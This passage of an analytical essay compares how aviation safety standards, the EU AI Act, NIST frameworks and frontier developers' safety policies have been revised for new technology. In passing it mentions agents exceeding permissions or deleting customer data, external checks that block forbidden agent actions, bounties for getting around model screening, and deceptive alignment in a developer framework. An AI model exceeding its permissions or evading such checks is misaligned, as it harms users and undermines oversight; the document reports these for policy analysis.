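Defenders of the existing series make the good practical point that an autonomous car still has wiring, memory chips and brakes, and that a fault in any of them can kill someone. Developers need the methods in ISO 26262 to produce safety evidence for these parts, even if they use UL 4600 or another standard for the vehicle as a whole.

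Joyce and colleagues, who work for the safety consultancy Critical Systems Labs, also argue that ISO/PAS 8800 does more than patch an old approach. They say it addresses the particular difficulties of AI, and that most of its content would be useful in other industries, including aerospace, until those industries have their own standards. The consultancy has an interest in promoting methods it can advise clients on. Still, the specification's reliance on project-specific arguments is a real change from rating a fixed list of methods, which supports their view.

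ISO is now turning the specification into a series of full standards. In October 2026, it registered a project for the part on general requirements, which will not depend on any particular AI technology. Later parts will add detail for methods such as machine learning, and the committee intends the structure to accommodate new methods as they appear. This approach resembles the "major surgery" that the DO-178C committee turned down. The car industry has less established practice to protect than aviation had, because its only dedicated AI safety specification is two years old.

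## What happened when safety standards were rewritten?

The FAA has made one large rewrite, of its design rules for small aeroplanes, and the new rules are in force. It has also worked on two projects to find a more general basis for approving aircraft software. These produced three general properties and a set of twenty criteria, but neither project had led to an accepted alternative to DO-178C when their sponsors last reported on them.

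### New rules for small aeroplanes

Part 23 of the US aviation regulations covers small aeroplanes. In September 2016, the FAA's head, Michael Huerta, promised that the agency would stop telling manufacturers how to build these aeroplanes and concentrate on whether they were safe. His reason was that manufacturers kept bringing new ideas and the agency's certification processes had struggled to keep up (Beasley, 2016, *FAA to Loosen Reins on Small-Airplane Certifications*).

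The rewritten rules are amendment 64 to Part 23. They state goals, which applicants meet using methods the FAA accepts. Standards bodies such as ASTM International supply much of the detail.

Load alleviation systems show where the old detail went. These systems typically move an aircraft's control surfaces to reduce the force of a gust on its wings, which lets designers use a lighter structure. If the system fails in turbulence, the wings may have to bear the full force. The FAA's *Small Airplane Issues List* (2022), which warns applicants about designs that need special attention, notes that the regulations do not account for how system failures affect these loads. An applicant working under amendment 63 or earlier may therefore need a special condition. Under amendment 64, the applicant instead puts the special condition's requirements into its certification plan as an accepted means of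 compliance.

The engineers do much the same work either way, but the legal form is different. The FAA has to publish a special condition as a proposed rule, whereas it can agree on a means of compliance while planning the project. Using means of compliance should reduce the special-conditions workload that the FAA complained about in 2009, but outsiders may have less chance to comment. An engineer who reads only the regulation also will not learn what evidence the FAA expects.

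The FAA still handles some new techniques case by case. Its *Small Airplane Issues List* (2025) tells applicants who want to use additive manufacturing (3D printing) to ask their certification office for a memorandum and supply the information it requires. Depending on that information, the project may then need an issue paper.

Otto Aerospace is developing a business jet under Part 23 and applied for approval in September 2025. AVweb's *Otto Aerospace Sets Certification Basis For Phantom 3500* reported in June 2026 that the company and the FAA had settled which rules the aircraft must meet. The company was still working out how to show that the aircraft meets them. Aircraft projects normally settle the rules before the methods, so the rewrite did not cause this order. But a goal-based rule leaves more to work out in the second step because it specifies less about the design.

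Otto expects its jet to enter service by 2030, about five years after the application. At that pace, aircraft designed entirely under the new rules will need many more years to build up a useful accident record. Determining whether the rewrite has made approval quicker would require a comparison of the time and cost of similar projects before and after it, and Huerta's promise and a few entries in an issues list don't provide one.

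### From 71 objectives to three properties

In December 2015, the FAA invited industry and government specialists to a workshop on aircraft software, hardware and complete systems. It wanted to know whether a few general statements could cover what the existing standards require. *The Overarching Properties & Overarching Properties Related Arguments* (Holloway, 2022) lists the work on DO-178C and the later attempt to reconstruct the reasoning behind that standard among the motives for the new project.

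After two more meetings, the group had three statements, which it called the Overarching Properties. The FAA presented them at a public workshop in Texas in September 2016. According to Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, reactions ranged from "madder than a wet hen" to eager, and enough people were in favour for the work to continue. The group settled the final text in April 2019, with mostly minor changes. Apart from small changes of grammar, it reads:

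- Intent: the defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- Correctness: the implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behaviour, in foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the defined intended behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

"Desired behaviour" is what everyone with a say in the design, including regulators and safety assessors, needs the product to do or avoid doing. "Defined intended behaviour" is the written record of those needs, usually a set of requirements. An impact is unacceptable if it undermines the safety assessment. The group chose these unfamiliar phrases because people tend to ignore a written definition when they think they already know a word such as "requirement".

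Suppose a crew needs a warning when fuel falls below 500 kg. If an engineer writes 50 kg in the requirements, the product lacks Intent, even if the software meets them exactly. If the requirements are right but the warning fails whenever the fuel is very cold, the product lacks Correctness. Now suppose the company reuses software from another aircraft, and it includes an unneeded routine for moving fuel between tanks. If that routine could start by accident and unbalance the aircraft, the product lacks Innocuity.

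Holloway explains the approach by imagining an oracle that is never wrong. If the oracle confirmed that a product had all three properties, a regulator could approve it without knowing how it was developed. Real regulators have no oracle, so they have to ask whether the three properties are enough and whether a particular product has them. Holloway thinks regulators will still need to look at the development process to answer the second question.

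On the first question, Holloway has challenged sceptics to think of a product that has all three properties but should not be approved, and by 2019 nobody had. This is weaker support than it sounds, because desired behaviour is defined to include everything that regulations and the safety assessment require, so almost any good reason to refuse approval counts as a failure of Intent.

The main exception is a hazard that the safety assessors miss. DO-178C has the same weakness, since it leaves the choice of requirements largely to other processes. The Intent property does make developers responsible for whether the written requirements are right. But an applicant must state two assumptions and need not justify either. One is that the people specifying the product know enough to express what they need. The other is that the properties do not cover the safety assessment itself. If that assessment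 is wrong, a dangerous product could still appear to have all three properties.

### Deciding whether a product has them

The working group spent most of 2017 and 2018 looking for criteria that regulators could use to judge a product. It tried direct criteria, which concern the finished product, and indirect criteria, which concern whether the developer's process is good enough to produce the properties. RESSAC, a European research project, tried the approach in several case studies, and its results in summer 2018 exposed deficiencies in both kinds of criteria.

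Aviation engineers had been arguing about process and product since at least 2003, and agreeing on three properties did not settle the argument. The group gave up on fixed criteria and decided that each applicant should write an explicit argument for why its product has the properties. Developers of autonomous vehicles do much the same under UL 4600. Holloway wrote in 2019 that it was too soon to know whether the group's approach would work in practice, since people need training and experience to evaluate arguments and even experts can find it hard. The group published a guide to writing and assessing the arguments in January 2022.

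Even before that guide, the properties came with eight constraints on how an applicant may demonstrate them. Most would be familiar to DO-178C users. The applicant must define a process and follow it, keep records under control, and provide stronger evidence for Intent at higher assurance levels. The safety assessment must also cover the whole product.

The Correctness property compares only the written record of what people want with the finished product. Nobody can check that reliably in one step unless the product is very simple, and some people worried about giving developers too much freedom. The group therefore added a constraint that developers who work through several tiers of detail from requirements to code must define how they will show that the tiers agree. With five tiers, for example, they could check each of the four steps from one tier to the next, then explain why those checks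 are enough to link the top tier to the bottom one. The constraint allows any number of tiers, which some members of the DO-178C committee had wanted.

The properties were not meant to replace DO-178C, and Holloway stresses that companies could keep using it. Holloway also suggests that a company trying the properties for the first time could propose an existing standard as its process for showing them. That would make the first project easier, but it would reveal little about whether the properties can support a different kind of evidence, since the company would produce the same evidence as before.

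### The charge of abstraction

Some critics consider the properties too abstract to be practical. In *From Skepticism to Understanding* (2025), Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction is an advantage, because general properties can apply to technologies that existing standards do not cover. They list fourteen case studies: six of conventional systems, three of software tools and five of systems that use machine learning. They conclude that "real and realistic projects" are using the properties successfully.

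One machine learning study examined a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's backup power supply. The team established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because it could not show that its data was representative enough. The team used the properties to identify what was missing, but could not use them to determine how much data would have been enough.

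Daw and Holloway name no product that a regulator has approved on the basis of the three properties. The case studies are therefore good evidence that engineers can organise an argument around the properties, but weaker evidence about whether a regulator would accept it. Holloway is also one of the main people behind the project and a long-standing critic of DO-178C's approach.

Their reply contains a more modest case for the properties, which I find easier to accept.

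A fixed list of objectives is efficient when people agree on what a technology has to achieve and how to show it. When they do not, the applicant has to propose the objectives as well as the activities, and the properties give both sides a framework for negotiating. Daw and Holloway expect accepted methods to emerge from this experience, at which point the technology would be mature. On this view, the properties are mainly useful until somebody can write a more detailed standard.

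### A neural network on the runway

In its July 2026 report for the FAA, GE applied the properties to a harder problem, a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. Neural networks use images from cameras on the nose and both wings to estimate the aircraft's position and heading, and a conventional flight management system steers. The team assumed the system was at level A, where a failure could be catastrophic.

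A network can give a wrong answer for an ordinary image, and training alone doesn't equip it to detect the mistake. The team therefore looked for protection outside the network. It used three sets of cameras and networks, and required the flight management system to announce a failure if all three estimates disagreed for ten consecutive cycles. Engineers can certify the flight management system under existing standards. But networks trained on similar data might make the same mistake at the same time, and a check for disagreement would miss it.

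The team considered its approach a good foundation but left open some of the most important questions, including how to test efficiently whether a dataset represents complex operating conditions and how to estimate a network's probability of failure the way engineers do for an ordinary sensor. It also kept its arguments general, so engineers on a real project would need a plan about as detailed as one for a traditional standard.

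According to *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, the FAA and NASA were still considering the properties as a basis for an alternative means of compliance more than ten years after the first workshop. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the FAA had meanwhile used an ordinary issue paper for Collins Aerospace's altitude-advice network.

### Twenty criteria for judging another standard

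The joint EASA and FAA task force had the more practical aim of letting aviation companies use products developed under other industries' standards. It called its twenty criteria the Abstraction Layer. The FAA's *Software Assurance Challenges* (2019), a presentation from around the time work began, showed the project alongside the Overarching Properties and gave ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 as examples of standards the task force might assess.

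EASA and FAA's *SW&AEH Task Force "Abstraction Layer"* (2023) explains how the task force derived the criteria. For each process in DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, members identified what developers do, what it is meant to achieve and why that matters. The intended achievement became a criterion, and the reason it matters became the rationale. DO-178C doesn't state many of its reasons, so the group had to infer some of them from the text.

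Each criterion also has a list of more specific items, graded by assurance level, and a standard must satisfy all the applicable items to meet the criterion in full. Three examples show how much detail they contain:

| Criterion | What the process must ensure | One of the items |
|---|---|---|
| Specify requirements | Developers understand and record in detail what the product should do | At levels A to C, developers refine software requirements until they can write code directly from them |
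| Verify requirements | The product meets its requirements in its operating environment | At levels A and B, verification is independent of the work of building the product |
| Detect unintended function | Tests based on requirements have exercised each element of the product | Developers measure this coverage and justify or correct any gaps |

The task force found it hardest to decide how general the criteria should be. If they were too specific, only DO-178C would pass, but if they were too general, assessors might miss a safety gap. The resulting criteria keep much of DO-178C's reasoning. A car manufacturer's process could pass if its engineers refine requirements into code and test the code against them. The usual way of meeting the item on refining requirements would not work for a neural network, because nobody writes its detailed behaviour.

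The task force excluded AI and machine learning from the criteria and noted that these technologies would need new methods of learning assurance. It also did not specifically analyze the supplements on object-oriented technology and formal methods. The criteria can therefore help aviation borrow from industries that build software in a similar way, but they do not solve the problem machine learning creates.

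General wording can also make a standard stricter. DO-178C specifies which objectives need independent checking at each level, while the criteria set a general expectation of independence at levels A and B. The task force acknowledged that this departs from DO-178C's approach, which let the committee decide case by case where independence was worth the cost.

### The trial on ISO 26262

The task force chose ISO 26262 for its trial ahead of a standard for drone software and a railway standard. EASA and FAA call the experience "very successful and efficient". A few months later, Duvivier (2024) described the assessment as incomplete in slides presented in *Webinar Task Force SW&AEH "Abstraction Layer"*. The team did not publish its results, because the only purpose of the trial was to test the criteria. These accounts can both be true, because the trial gave the team confidence that people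 can use the criteria but did not establish that ISO 26262 is good enough for aircraft.

The slides also warn that no other standard is likely to meet all the criteria. Assessors would have to record the gaps and propose ways to fill them. They might recommend a standard only for hardware or only for lower assurance levels.

Collins Aerospace explained at the same event why this could still be worthwhile. It was developing a level D product and wanted to use software and electronics from a car industry supplier that already had evidence of compliance with ISO 26262. Without a way to use that evidence, Collins would have to work backwards from the finished components to produce the documents that aviation standards require, which is expensive.

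By May 2024, Collins had held preliminary talks with the FAA and was still trying to get access to the supplier's records. One of the risks Collins listed was that evidence good enough for the car industry might not satisfy aviation regulators. The twenty criteria make that question more precise, but someone still has to examine the records and decide whether the evidence is good enough.

Recognizing a whole standard takes much longer. Industry groups must first agree on a candidate and assess it with the regulators. A feasibility study must then determine whether the gaps can be filled at a worthwhile cost before regulators draft general guidance. The regulators do not plan to apply the criteria to individual products, because different assessors might reach different results. A company that needs only one component may find it quicker to negotiate its own issue paper.

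In EASA's announcement of the criteria, the FAA's Lirio Liu described them as a framework for exploring how other industries' best practices could apply in aviation. The FAA's *Abstraction Layer Information*, last updated in April 2024, lists the task force's two published reports but no recognised alternative standard.

### Agreement on goals, argument over evidence

In both software projects, people agreed on goals much faster than on the evidence needed to show that the goals were met. The first group agreed on its three properties within nine months, then spent about two years on criteria for judging them before abandoning the attempt. The joint task force had a first version of its twenty criteria in two years. Two and a half years later, it had an incomplete trial and a procedure for recognising other standards.

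This is partly because a general goal lets people put off their disagreements. Someone who trusts testing and someone who trusts a careful process can both accept that software should meet its requirements. They disagree once an applicant asks whether its test results are enough.

Detail also returned in every case, as constraints on the Overarching Properties, as items under the twenty criteria, and as means of compliance for small aeroplanes. The rewrites are still useful, because when the detail is in a separate document, a regulator can change it without revising the goal, as the FAA can now do for load alleviation systems. But this helps with a new technology only if the goal does not depend on the old assumptions. The twenty criteria are still written for software that people produce by refining requirements into code, so both the criteria and the detail beneath them would have to change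 to accommodate machine learning.

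## How are AI laws and official AI standards being updated?

The EU's AI Act also had to cover a technology that its drafters had not planned for. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use, so software for ranking job applicants would face strict rules and a spam filter almost none. During the negotiations, companies began selling models that could do both tasks and many others. The Council and the Parliament therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models before the Act was published in July 2024, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

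### Rules for uses and rules for models

The part of the Act that governs uses of AI has four tiers. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The second tier is high-risk systems, whose providers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III. That list covers uses in eight areas, including employment and law enforcement. In the third tier, which includes chatbots, providers mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act sets almost no requirements for the remaining systems.

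The chapter on general-purpose models applies regardless of how customers use a model. Developers must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it. If the model poses a "systemic risk", the developer must also assess and reduce that risk.

The two parts fit together well when one company makes the model and another makes a product with a clear purpose. Nannini, Smith and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that such a product involves two regulated objects. If a software company builds a recruitment tool on another developer's language model, that developer is responsible for the model and the software company for the tool.

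The EU AI Act's rules fit less well when a product has no particular purpose. Under the Act, the provider determines what a system is for, and a customer who turns a general assistant into a high-risk system can become its provider, with all the duties that follow. An amendment to the Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires the original provider to give that customer technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A line in the terms of use could therefore leave the customer with all of a provider's duties and much less help in meeting them.

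### What 10<sup>25</sup> operations stand for

Lawmakers could not sort general-purpose models by use, so they sorted them by capability. Since capability is hard to measure, they also used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, as of 27 July 2026, a model poses a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications).

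Engineers often estimate training computation for a language model as follows:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just below the threshold. With 200 billion parameters and the same data, it takes 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the presumption applies. If researchers found a way to train a model as capable as the 200-billion-parameter one with half the computation, the new model would fall just below the threshold.

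The law allows for models being misclassified in either direction. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer whose model is above the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so the threshold mostly determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case.

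The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the law mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year, but gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. The threshold had not changed by late July. It isn't obvious whether it should rise or fall. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because the same capability now takes less computation. But if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, the threshold may need to rise as more models exceed it.

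### Which parts can change without a new law

The Commission can change the threshold and several other parts of the law through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a new vote on the whole text. Parliament or the Council can block such an act within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission's original powers to adopt these acts run for five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

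| Part of the Act | How it can change | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Delegated act, within the eight existing areas | The first review, in May 2026, proposed no change |
| The eight areas themselves | New legislation | First review due by August 2028 |
| Banned practices | New legislation | One ban added in July 2026 |
| Computation threshold | Delegated act | Unchanged as of 27 July 2026 |

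The European Commission must review the AI Act's high-risk uses and bans every year, and its *Article 112* page sets out a wider review every four years from August 2028. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, reported that the first annual review had missed its August 2025 deadline.

For that review, the Commission consulted governments, received 547 responses from the public and analysed 3,791 reported incidents. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) found that almost half of the incidents fell outside the AI Act or were covered well enough by other EU laws. About 30% needed a closer look. The clearest gap was AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The existing bans on manipulation did not cover it because the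 software does not manipulate its victims into doing anything.

Parliament and the Council banned such systems in July 2026, and the ban took effect on 2 December. The review was only partly responsible, since Bertuzzi reported that lawmakers were already pushing for a ban in March. The incident data ended in May 2025, almost a year before the report appeared.

In *The AI Omnibus*, AlgorithmWatch objects that lawmakers put the ban into a bill presented as technical simplification, even though the Act has a review process for banned practices. But that process can only produce a recommendation, so a new ban still needed legislation. Its complaint about what lawmakers left out is more persuasive. Stakeholders had asked for a ban on emotion recognition in migration, for example, and the Commission only marked the subject for further consideration.

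Mental-health chatbots show how the list of eight areas limits the Commission. One government and many stakeholders asked whether these chatbots should be classed as high-risk when they are not medical devices. The Commission replied that most do not match any listed use, and that it would monitor them. It can add a new use if it has evidence of comparable harm, but only within one of the listed areas. If no area fits, it must ask Parliament and the Council for a new law.

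### Standards that arrived after the deadline

For high-risk systems, the Act sets goals, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. EU product law has worked this way since 1985. The Commission requests a standard, the European standards bodies write it, and the Commission checks it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. If a company follows a cited standard, authorities presume that it has met the matching legal requirements (a "presumption of conformity"). Like DO-178C in aviation, these standards are formally optional, but most companies will probably prefer following them to arguing from the text of the law that they comply.

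Two of the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint AI committee in June 2021. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, the Commission asked them for standards by April 2025. The committee missed that deadline. In June 2025, the Commission replaced the request with one based on the finished law and extended the deadline to August, which the committee also missed. The committee published its first harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, in October 2026. The others, including those on risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity, were still in development.

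The original schedule was very optimistic, giving the committee 23 months to write a whole set of standards for a law that was still changing. Aviation's committee needed seven years for DO-178C, a revision of an existing text, and its machine-learning standard is taking even longer. A delay was therefore predictable from the record of other industries and doesn't show that the European committee was unusually slow.

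To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts after a successful public enquiry, without the usual further vote. They aimed to finish by the end of 2026. Skipping the vote removes a chance to find mistakes, so users may have to deal with more of them after publication.

General-purpose models have no harmonised standards, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

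The drafting also led to a dispute about secrecy. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes. When it asked for these, officials replied that they did not receive the minutes directly and had no documents showing who the experts worked for.

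The European Commission told the Ombudsman that standard-setting is private and based on consensus. It said that its staff attend meetings as observers and that it would check every finished standard against the law. The complainant relied on a 2016 court ruling that treats harmonised standards as part of EU law. On that view, a private committee is helping to write the law, and the public should be able to see who its members are.

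On 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She noted that the Commission had taken steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, but she encouraged it to press them for more openness and made several suggestions. The decision leaves the existing procedure in place. Openness matters more for these standards than for purely technical ones, because a committee that specifies how much human oversight is enough also decides how well the law protects people.

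### Sixteen more months

In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties until standards and other support for companies were ready. The Annex III duties would apply six months after the Commission confirmed this, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. They postponed the Annex III duties by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have begun.

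The case for the delay is that the standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. According to the amendment's preamble, keeping the original date would have led to an unjustifiable increase in costs. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, thinks the authorities' lack of readiness was the more important reason. Companies can show compliance without a harmonised standard, but the law can't be enforced without authorities to do it.

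The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo disagrees with the remedy. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo argues that the Act's main problems are in its design, so a later date mostly gives everyone "more time to remain uncertain". Raposo's examples include:

- **Standards:** they are supposed to work across sectors as different as healthcare and policing, so a standard that suits one may be almost meaningless in another.
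- **Assessments:** some products need checks under several EU laws, and few assessment bodies are qualified to do them all.
- **The computation threshold:** only a few frontier developers can judge with confidence whether a model crosses it.

The point about the threshold is the weakest, because a company that trains a model with close to 10<sup>25</sup> operations should have good records of its computation, and most companies are far below the threshold. The point about standards is stronger, because a committee could finish every document on time and still write standards too general for a hospital to use.

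Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", which is too harsh. The amendment narrows the definition of a safety component, lets assessment bodies apply once for several laws, and moves machinery out of the Act's main regime and into the EU's own machinery law. It also requires the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and product laws together. This requirement responds to the problem of general standards, but the new standards are supposed to build on the AI standards that are still missing.

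The delay also increases the number of products that can avoid the high-risk rules, because the rules do not apply to a system already on the market when they start unless its design changes significantly. If a company sells the first unit of a recruitment system on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Companies update AI software often, so many systems will probably lose the exemption within a few years. But regulators will have to decide which updates are significant, and aviation's changed-product rule shows how hard that can be when many small changes add up.

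### An agent that picks its own steps

AI agents are a useful test of the Act because they can be used for so many purposes. An agent typically combines a general-purpose model with tools such as a web browser or a payment system, and decides for itself which steps to take. The original Act did not use the term. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions of systems and models are enough to cover agents, but calls this view "only preliminary". MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reported doubts about whether every agent counts as an AI system.

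Suppose an employer gives a general office agent access to its email, calendar and personnel files. A manager tells the agent to fill a vacancy. The agent decides to collect CVs, score them and send rejections.

| Part of the Act | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation | Yes, whichever tools the agent uses |
| Transparency duties | Yes, because the agent writes to applicants |
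| High-risk duties | Clearly, if the provider intended the agent for recruitment. Otherwise, somebody must work out who the provider is |
| General-purpose model duties | Yes, but to the developer of the model |
| Systemic-risk duties | To the same developer, if the model qualifies. Autonomy and tool use can count towards this |

The high-risk duties are the hardest to apply. If the agent's maker excluded recruitment in its terms of use, the employer may have become the provider by changing the agent's purpose. But the manager only asked for a result, and the agent chose to score people. The Act assumes that a person decides what a system is for before it goes into use, but here the agent made part of that decision later.

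According to the law firm Arthur Cox, draft guidelines from the Commission would treat linked systems, including agents that coordinate their actions, as one system if their combined purpose or output materially influences a decision about a person. A company could not avoid the rules by splitting CV review and scoring between two agents. The test still depends on a high-risk purpose.

An agent can also do serious damage outside the eight areas. Nannini and colleagues classify a recruitment agent as high-risk. In their classification, a coding agent that runs programs and manages cloud servers mainly has to meet the transparency duties, plus cybersecurity law if its code goes into certain products. A company whose coding agent can delete its customers' data could therefore have fewer duties under the AI Act than one that uses an agent to sort CVs. The duties on the underlying model may reduce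 this risk, but the model's developer doesn't decide which servers the agent can reach.

The Act is also hard to apply to agents that change during use. A substantial modification that the provider did not plan for can require a new assessment. In aviation, an engineer designs a change and submits it for approval, but an agent's behaviour may change without anyone designing it, because the agent has stored new memories or found a new tool. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. EASA's proposed ban on continuous learning in safety-related systems would avoid this problem in aviation.

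The draft European standards may cover some of this. Nannini and colleagues expect the cybersecurity standard to address where a provider should enforce limits on an agent's permissions. They argue for enforcing them outside the model, so that a separate program can block a forbidden action even if the model attempts it. But detailed research on attacks against agents came too late for the drafts they examined. They also cite a report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

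The 2026 amendment added "Agentic AI" to the law as an example in a category for emerging technologies. But the category belongs to a list of codes for what outside assessment bodies are qualified to check. Within Annex III, the list covers only biometric systems, so it would not subject the recruitment agent to outside assessment. Guidance is being updated a little faster. In July, the European Commission (2026) published guidelines on the Act's transparency duties and described them as covering both chatbots and agents.

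### Additions to a voluntary core

The United States has no equivalent federal law, although some states now regulate frontier developers. Its main official document on AI risk is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published in January 2023. Its core has four functions: govern (set responsibilities), map (identify the context and risks), measure and manage. The framework does not set a level of acceptable risk.

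NIST has extended this core with profiles. Its generative AI profile came out in July 2024, 18 months after the framework. It lists 12 risks, including confidently stated falsehoods, and suggests just over 200 actions linked to parts of the core. NIST could publish it without reopening the core or asking Congress. Because compliance is voluntary, the profile did not need a transition period or qualified assessors.

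In August 2025, NIST proposed another kind of addition, called control overlays. An overlay selects measures from the agency's general catalogue of security controls and adapts them to a particular situation. Two of the five proposed overlays were for AI agents, one for a single agent and one for several working together. Because overlays extend the security catalogue rather than the AI framework, an organisation that deploys agents may have to combine the framework's core, a profile and an overlay, much as an aviation company has to combine supplements.

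The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework itself. This would change which risks the framework mentions but leave its four functions in place. NIST had already planned to formally review the framework by 2028.

The international standards bodies have also favoured general texts that they can add to. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how organisations should manage AI, with assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and regular improvement. It can apply to new kinds of AI without revision because it sets few requirements for how particular systems work. For the same reason, an organisation's certification under the standard is weak evidence that a given product is safe. The European committee wrote its own quality management standard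 for the AI Act, which focuses more on the risks a product creates for people.

ISO's AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, dates from 2022, and its committee began drafting an amendment on generative AI instead of replacing the text. The top level of the vocabulary's automation scale is for a system that can change its own goals or intended domain of use without outside control, which Nannini and colleagues call "the domain of science fiction". The office agent is not at that level, since the manager set its goal, but neither the scale nor the AI Act specifies who is responsible for the purposes it takes on while pursuing that goal.

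## How have AI developers changed their own safety frameworks?

The largest AI developers wrote safety rules for their most advanced models before any law required them to. These frontier safety frameworks set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a framework. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

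A company can revise its own framework much faster than a committee can revise an aviation standard. Anthropic issued eight revisions in under three years.

### Thresholds, tests and decisions

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a safety framework requires more protection. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic tests models for this ability. If a model has it, Anthropic uses separate programs to screen users' requests and the model's answers, and rewards outsiders who find ways around the screening. It also protects the model's weights from theft, because a thief could run the model without these safeguards.

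Tests can easily understate what a model can do. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques that a determined attacker would use, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Developers therefore try to set warning thresholds that a model will reach before it becomes dangerous. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective computation, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. The company later found that it could not predict that far ahead with confidence.

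At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and senior leaders decide. An AI developer therefore does all the work that aviation divides among a standards committee, a manufacturer and a regulator.

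In this table, "extended" means that the company kept the framework's basic logic.

| Framework | Date | Main changes | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels, preset tests, promise to pause | First version |
| Anthropic 2.0 | October 2024 | Arguments replace preset tests | New method, same promise |
| Anthropic 2.1 | March 2025 | More thresholds for weapons and AI research | Extended |
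| Anthropic 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard covers fewer insiders | Same logic, narrower cover |
| Anthropic 3.0 | February 2026 | Promise to pause depends on competitors; regular risk reports | Rewritten |
| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Revised thresholds, more outside review | Extended |
| OpenAI 1 | December 2023 | Four risk levels in four categories | First version |
| OpenAI 2 | April 2025 | Two levels in three categories; clause on competitors | Partly rewritten |
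| Google DeepMind 1.0 | May 2024 | Critical capability levels | First version |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | February 2025 | Deceptive alignment added | Extended |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | September 2025 | Sharper thresholds, fuller risk assessment | Extended |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | April 2026 | Tracked capability levels, governance section | Extended |

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting version 2.

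### Anthropic replaces its tests, then its promise

Anthropic's first policy specified much of the testing in advance. Version 2.0 instead required staff to make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also raised the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. The last round under the old rule had finished three days late.

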